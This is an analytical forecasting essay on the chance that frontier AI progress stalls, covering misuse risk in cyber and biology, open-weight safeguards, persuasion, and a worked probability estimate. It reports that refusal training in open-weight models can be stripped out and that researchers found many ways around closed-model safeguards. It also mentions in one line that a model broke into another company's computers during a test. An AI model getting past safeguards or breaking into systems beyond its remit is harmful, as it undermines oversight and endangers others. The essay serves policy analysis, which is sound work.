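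The reason for the gap matters for a forecast that starts in December 2026. If manual skill was the main obstacle, the spread of existing models would change little. If wrong advice was the obstacle, newer models may already have removed part of it, and a stall would not undo that. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the models available in May scored 55% to 61% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, compared with 22% for leading experts. The laboratory trial's result is therefore best treated as a low estimate of what today's models can do for a novice.

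People with some laboratory training may be a greater concern than novices, because they need less help and are better at recognising a wrong answer. Neither study tested whether AI makes people with this training more dangerous in a laboratory.

Biological attacks are rare even though some people already have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to kill large numbers of others seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. AI could make more of them capable of an attack. Even if it helped each person only a little, the expected harm could be large because one successful attack might kill so many. This risk is hard to estimate from trials, which measure the average help AI gives and can't show how much it would help the rare person who would carry out an attack.

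AI's biological capabilities might keep improving even if general-purpose models stalled. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes specialised models, much smaller than frontier models, that helped researchers design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses don't infect people, and the work could lead to new medicines. But teams could keep improving such models on modest budgets during a stall.

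### Why biological defences take years

A company can copy a software fix to a billion computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested in people, manufactured, shipped and injected into each person. Western countries first approved Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extraordinarily fast and drew on years of earlier research, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Improving ventilation and stockpiling protective equipment also take years, because they involve millions of buildings and large public budgets.

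Suppose a country needs five years to build good defences against new diseases but has only seven months to prepare. Its defences would be ready more than four years too late. Delaying attackers by another two months would hardly matter, though the same delay could give a software company enough time to finish its repairs. Heim and Pilz warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model would do little to help defenders.

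For biology, then, the length of the window matters less than what stays difficult after it closes. One remaining obstacle is getting the materials. Companies make DNA to order, and responsible ones check each sequence and customer first. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers that skip these checks can win the orders that others refuse. The checks are also less reliable for new designs, because most compare orders with known dangerous sequences.

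American policy has begun to deal with the second problem. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, from October 13, 2026, suppliers have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do this. Homeland Security Newswire notes that biosecurity experts gave the new rules only qualified praise. National rules also leave a determined buyer free to look for a supplier abroad.

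### What safeguards on open weights can and cannot do

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and fix safeguards that fail. Once the weights are public, the developer loses all these controls over copies that other people run. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights and some skill can undo. When Anthropic's researchers undid this training in GLM-5.3, the model kept most of its normal abilities.

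CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused inconsistently even before anyone modified it. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten attack-building tasks that didn't state one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused nothing in cyber and biology tests by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber tests. The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states malicious intent, which a careful attacker would not reveal.

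Refusals still stop casual misuse by people who would not know how to alter a model, and they work on services where the operator keeps them in place. But they should not count for much in an estimate of what a capable criminal group or government could do. One skilled person can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with thousands of others.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept most of these limits in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. They add that ordinary customers can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for their own work. They conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model more strictly before release than a closed one, because developers can do so little afterwards. They also argue that the largest models need so much computing power and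 expertise that well-resourced groups pose most of the danger. That is true of the largest models today, but in a stall developers would fit more of the same ability into smaller ones.

The most useful safeguards therefore come before release. A developer can test a model for dangerous skills, let defenders use it first, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities. Leaving material out works poorly for cyber because, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, a model can devise attacks using general programming skill. It seems more promising in biology, where specialist facts matter more, although a model with web access can look some of them up.

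Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of models from xAI and Google. xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user at once, but Z.ai cannot do that for GLM-5.2.

### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud needs much less capability than an attack on a browser, so the time to prepare for most of it has already run out. Existing models can write a convincing message, supposedly from a client, asking an accounting firm to send a tax refund to a new bank account. If frontier AI stopped improving, such messages would stay about as convincing, but criminals would send more of them. The firm can protect itself cheaply by ringing the client on a number it already has. Labels on AI-generated text or images would help less, because Tse and colleagues note that people who run open-weight models themselves can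 remove the labels.

AI models could keep getting more persuasive during a stall. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to hold a political conversation with an AI. Most people would not sit through such a conversation with a stranger's chatbot, so the effect on an election could be much smaller.

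### Adapting to a capability or restricting it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should not rely on restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities. The cost of reproducing a capability falls so fast that controlling it permanently would require very intrusive monitoring of computers and their users. She calls the time before a capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences.

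Jamie Bernardi and colleagues develop a similar idea in their 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish measures that change what AI can do or who has it from measures that reduce the harm from a given level of spread. The second kind can stop a harmful use, limit its damage or help people recover. For the accounting firm, such measures would be a second login step, separate backups of client files, and insurance.

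A stall makes it easier for defenders to adapt, because they can study one known set of capabilities for years without a new release making their work outdated. Open-weight models also give better tools to defenders that closed developers have not chosen to serve. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios. Both companies benefit when people think well of open models, but running a model privately does help defenders when their files are confidential or a closed service refuses security work.

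Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster. A criminal group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital may have to keep an old scanner running for ten years because nobody can update its software without new safety tests. If a release proves to be a mistake, nobody can recall the weights, so a government that relies on adaptation cannot undo that choice later.

This reply is strongest where defences take longest to put in place. For most software, it seems reasonable to restrict a capability for a few months and then release it openly, because that is enough time for many repairs and defenders left out of early access then get the tool too. In biology, a similar delay helps little, so developers and governments have a much better case for never releasing certain capabilities openly, and for acting before a model has them. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments prepare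 ways to slow the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers, including by controlling access to computing power.

Restriction also does nothing for defenders unless somebody uses the delay to prepare. An analyst assessing a delay should ask which repairs, rules or stockpiles will exist at the end that would not exist without it. If the median company still takes 43 days to install a critical repair after a six-month delay, its customers are about as exposed as before.

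### Measures that help in either case

Governments and companies can make some of these decisions without knowing whether progress will stall. Applying software patches as soon as vendors release them reduces the risk from today's models and from any better ones, as does automating updates on equipment that owners tend to forget, such as office routers. Axios reports that multi-factor authentication and other identity checks are becoming more important as organisations have less time to patch, because these checks can limit what an intruder does with an unpatched flaw.

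Paying to maintain widely used free software would also help, since volunteers may not have time to fix the flaws a model can find. Early access programmes should include suppliers to hospitals, water companies and small businesses, so that more defenders have time to prepare.

In biology, compulsory screening of DNA orders works against dangerous customers whether they got their design from a textbook, an existing model or a future one. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Part of its job is to use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines. Disease monitoring, protective equipment and spare vaccine capacity would also help in a natural epidemic, so a government could justify much of their cost even if no one misused AI to make a virus.

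A stall would change how much to spend on some security measures. Searching old software until a model finds no more vulnerabilities is worth far more if that model stays the best available for five years than if a better one arrives in three months. Replacing a hospital's old equipment is worth doing in both cases, but if models keep improving, the hospital should first isolate whatever equipment it can from the internet this year.

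## Judging how likely a stall is

A stall could come from a technical ceiling, a collapse of investment, a break in chip supply or a deliberate pause. Each needs its own probability, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. For example, this year's progress in mathematics makes a ceiling less likely, but it has no bearing on the risk of a war over Taiwan, and it may make a pause more likely by alarming people.

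An estimate of how likely a stall is must also specify how long the stall lasts and by when it starts. The frontier rose little for 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of Epoch's capability index as a record. That period would count as a stall if the minimum length were one year but not if it were two. The estimates below are for a stall of at least two years that starts before the end of 2029.

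### What a technical ceiling would require

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues gives several reasons to expect progress to stall. Gains from larger models and from reasoning training may fade. Developers may run short of power, data or chips, and researchers may not find another idea as important as the transformer. Some researchers also suspect that models mostly memorise and recombine their training data, and that their broad knowledge makes their reasoning look stronger than it is. Others have found models forming abstract concepts and reasoning with them, and the question is unresolved.

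The paper's case against a ceiling is shorter but stronger. Researchers have kept finding better methods, and larger models and more reasoning training would still bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Progress would stop only if all of these failed at about the same time. The transformer accounted for more than 10% of the efficiency gains from better methods between 2012 and 2023, but the rest came from many other ideas. If any one line of research ended, progress would be more likely to slow than to stop.

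Physical limits also seem some way off. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could keep increasing training at the existing rate until about 2030, when a single run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's did. Such a run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. After that, a shortage of power would limit how fast training could grow rather than stop its growth.

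Difficulty learning from experience is a better candidate for a lasting barrier. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed considered memory and learning a key weakness but disagreed about whether existing methods could fix it. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models still struggle to improve through repeated attempts. But models can improve at other things while remaining poor at this, as they have for the past two years.

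### Two plateaus that did not last

In November 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported delays and disappointing results at companies trying to outdo GPT-4. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Hu and Tong that gains from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had plateaued. Later that month, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) said that the era of explosive growth might be ending. One reason it gave was that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was not reliably better than GPT-4.

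The narrow claim about larger models has held up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in early 2025. According to Hobbs and colleagues, users did not prefer it to an updated version of GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per output token. GPT-4.5 did score better on a range of tests, so its reception does not show that making models larger had stopped improving them.

The broader prediction failed because developers found another way to improve models. They trained models to reason in steps and let them spend longer on hard questions, an approach Hu and Tong described in the same article. Lee cites METR's estimates that GPT-4 could do software tasks that take a programmer four minutes, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could do tasks that take 40 minutes.

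The second claim followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Since scaling up pre-training no longer worked well, Newport expected better products but no more large leaps. The critic Gary Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. The Conversation's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025) suggested that the trend toward ever more complicated models might be starting to end with this release.

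Six months later, METR's central estimate of task length had risen from about three hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Hobbs and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-5 had seemed so disappointing. First, it scored 99.6% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but most users don't ask for help with competition mathematics. Second, its price per output token was the same as GPT-4o's, so the weak launch may reflect OpenAI's choice to build a cheap model as much as any limit on how capable a model it could build.

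Newport was partly right about where the gains would come. They have been largest in work that a computer can check, and an accountant who uses a chatbot only to write letters may have noticed little change since 2025. But both claims rested on the assumption that progress would end once one method weakened. A more convincing claim would also include a reason why no other method is likely to take over.

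### What measurements from 2026 show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warned that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, so other kinds of work may not have seen the same gains.

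*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the length of the tasks that models could finish was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing spending, which they cannot keep doing once reinforcement learning is a large part of the total.

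Progress at Anthropic had not slowed by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's examination of the company, which found that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in methods, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. This is still the best direct evidence against a ceiling before late 2027, although it comes from one company and most of what METR relied on is not public.

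The indices may exaggerate the acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that Epoch AI's index and METR's task lengths could share a measurement error, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. These problems make the rate of progress uncertain, but they can't account for all of the progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October, and those results don't depend on the choice of scale.

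### Slower growth is different from a stall

Some recent evidence points to slower progress. Epoch AI estimated in October that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Individual suppliers can depart from this trend. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the total computing power of the chips Broadcom makes and ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters.

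The effect on capability should be smaller than the fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth suggests, because better methods also make each chip more useful. From 2012 to 2023, these methods cut the computing needed for a given result about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective computing of about 17-fold a year before the slowdown and sevenfold after it. That is a fall from 4.1 doublings a year to 2.8, so if each doubling raises capability by a fixed amount, progress would be about 30% slower. It would stall only if effective computing stopped growing or further doublings stopped helping. The calculation is rough, since developers can also change the share of chips they use for training.

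Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People have reasonably cited this against predictions of runaway growth, but it doesn't point to a stall, because the same report said that the company's capability index had risen steadily. By late November, the head of the lab described AI's help in building new models as a major factor in its recent gains.

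Two tests of AI as a researcher also gave weak results. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had been spending roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With budgets of up to $10,000, the best two of six AI models improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

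These results are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon replace the people who develop it. But in both cases people had found better methods and could keep finding them, so the results are weak evidence of a ceiling on AI capabilities.

The most serious contrary evidence comes from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task models could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. If that continued, progress in offices might nearly stall while benchmark scores kept rising. Four months of data from one company are not conclusive, but such data should count for more than another benchmark record in judging what work a firm can hand over to a model.

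### Would a crash stop the frontier?

Developers can keep increasing their training budgets only while somebody expects a return. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five American companies with the highest capital spending would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue, so a crash could force it to cut research quickly, but Google could keep paying for research with its advertising income.

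There are therefore two probabilities to estimate: that investment collapses, and that the collapse stops every leading developer for two years. Past falls in technology shares are a rough guide to the first. The Nasdaq index, which is mostly technology shares, has lost more than half its value twice in the past 35 years, which implies about a 16% chance in any three-year period. The Bank of England considers share prices stretched on some measures, so 25% seems reasonable now.

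The second probability should be much lower. Computer processors kept getting faster after technology shares crashed in 2000, because the surviving companies still competed to make them. A figure of 15% allows for a financial crisis severe enough to hurt even the richest companies.

### Would a break in chip supply?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. A blockade, a war or a major earthquake there could cut off most new supply within weeks, and new factories elsewhere would take years to replace it. But installed chips would keep working, so whether AI stalled would depend on how far researchers could get with the computing power they already had.

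*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides improvements in training methods into those that help at any scale and those whose benefit appears only with a lot of computing power. Three methods of the first kind together made training a small model about 3.5 times as efficient. The second kind includes the transformer, which gave gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson estimates that such methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If so, researchers who can't get more chips will struggle to find the next big advance.

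DeepSeek shows that they can still achieve a lot. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. Tom Davidson also argues that researchers can often predict from smaller experiments what will work at large scale. The leading companies' existing chips would allow much larger experiments than most researchers have been able to run. Josephson's own tests used a very small model and left out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

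A break in supply would therefore probably slow frontier progress for the first two years without stopping it. It might even lead governments to prioritize AI development over other uses of scarce chips. No useful historical rate exists for a conflict over Taiwan, so the worked example below assumes a 10% chance of a serious break and a 25% chance that such a break would stop progress. An analyst who can consult regional specialists should replace the 10% with their estimate.

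### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* explains that the signers were asking for the ability to slow development later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

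Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more specific proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company that would otherwise produce a new generation every six months would produce one every nine months, or four generations in three years instead of six. Each new model would still be better than the last, so an analyst should treat this as a delay and not count it towards the probability of a stall.

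Amodei also proposed letting the government block risky training, which could cause a stall if regulators kept refusing permission. Others want AI companies to stop at once. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who considers it irrational to do capabilities research at a frontier company now, even if rivals continue. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test.

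OpenAI's experience with its Astra model suggests that a voluntary pause would be hard to sustain. In August, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's "critical" risk threshold and locked it down, but customers were using GPT-6 Astra by September.

An American pause alone would probably not cause a long stall. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December, and its developer could probably catch up within 4 to 14 months and then pass it. A two-year stall would need China's agreement, or controls strong enough to stop Chinese developers from catching up. It seems reasonable to assume a 15% chance that American frontier training halts within three years and, if it does, a 30% chance that the rest of the world also stops or fails to overtake. A serious accident could raise both probabilities within days.

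### What forecasters expected

Few forecasts estimate the probability of a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly fell between slower progress and continued rapid progress. Some of the experts thought a halt was plausible, but Hobbs and colleagues chose not to give probabilities. The closest figure comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance. Existing models have probably already surpassed part of what that scenario describes.

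Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on a hard programming test by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
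| METR task length at 80% success by end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low, partly because Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who gives a stall a high probability simply because they assume growth this fast must return to normal is making the same mistake.

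One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Forecasters have been better at predicting slow diffusion than fast progress. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

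This record makes a technical ceiling less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Most of the errors in the table have the same cause, the success of reasoning models, so there are far fewer independent failures than there appear to be. A prediction in the 1950s that passenger aircraft would soon stop getting faster would also have looked too cautious at first, but their speeds levelled off in about 1960.

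### A worked estimate

The figures in this table are assumptions. The chance of a ceiling is low because METR saw no major obstacle in the coming year and because developers already have better models they have not released. Most of the 5% falls in 2028 and 2029.

| Cause | Happens before the end of 2029 | Then stops the frontier for two years | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | 5% | 100%, by definition | 5% |
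| Collapse of investment | 25% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Break in chip supply | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Deliberate pause | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |

Adding the last column gives about 16%, but this counts some stalls twice. If models stopped improving, investors would probably leave, and that stall would be counted in both of the first two rows. A war over Taiwan could cause both a chip shortage and a crash. If 2 percentage points of the investment row overlap with a ceiling and 1 with a break in chip supply, the total is about 13%.

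The error from adding probabilities grows as they get larger. A pessimist who gave the four causes 30%, 40%, 20% and 30% would get an impossible total of 120%. If the causes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 76% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). If they tended to happen together, the chance would be lower, but never below 40%, the largest single figure.

Smaller budgets and weaker returns from each dollar of training might each only slow progress, but together they could also stop it. Allowing 2 percentage points for such combinations of causes brings the estimate to about 15%.

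The past gives a rough check. Modern AI's rapid progress began around 2012, and no two-year stall has started in the 14 years since. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have never happened, puts the chance of one starting in the next k years at k / (n + k + 1), where n is the number of years without one. For three years, that gives 3/18, or 17%. The rule assumes that a stall is equally likely to start in any year, which is doubtful when budgets and methods change so fast. Counting the flat period after GPT-4 as a stall would raise the answer to 31%, so the estimate depends more on how a stall is defined than on most other choices.

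Halving or doubling the 15% gives a range of about 7% to 30%, and any estimate within it seems defensible. A technical ceiling accounts for only about a third of the risk in the table, so someone planning for a stall should not assume that prices would keep falling and chips would stay plentiful.

### Which plans depend on the probability

Planning for diffusion is worth the money even if a stall is unlikely, because existing models will spread whether or not better ones arrive. In either case, the accounting firm has to connect its client files, decide who is responsible for a wrong return and train its staff.

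Suppose a ministry could spend $10 million helping small firms do this. The work might be worth $30 million in a stall and $20 million if progress continued, because new models would make some of it obsolete. The ministry would come out ahead either way, so it doesn't need to know how likely a stall is.

Other investments pay off only if models stop improving. A software company might spend $4 million tailoring its product to the quirks of today's best model. The work would save $14 million if that model stayed the best for years, but would be worthless if a better one soon replaced it. The company breaks even when the chance of a stall is 4/14, or about 29%. At a 15% chance, it should expect to lose $1.9 million.

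An analyst can save time by calculating this break-even probability first. If it is as low as 2% or as high as 80%, all defensible estimates of the likelihood of a stall fall on the same side of it and lead to the same decision. More work on the estimate is worthwhile only when the break-even probability falls within the defensible range, as it barely does for the software company.
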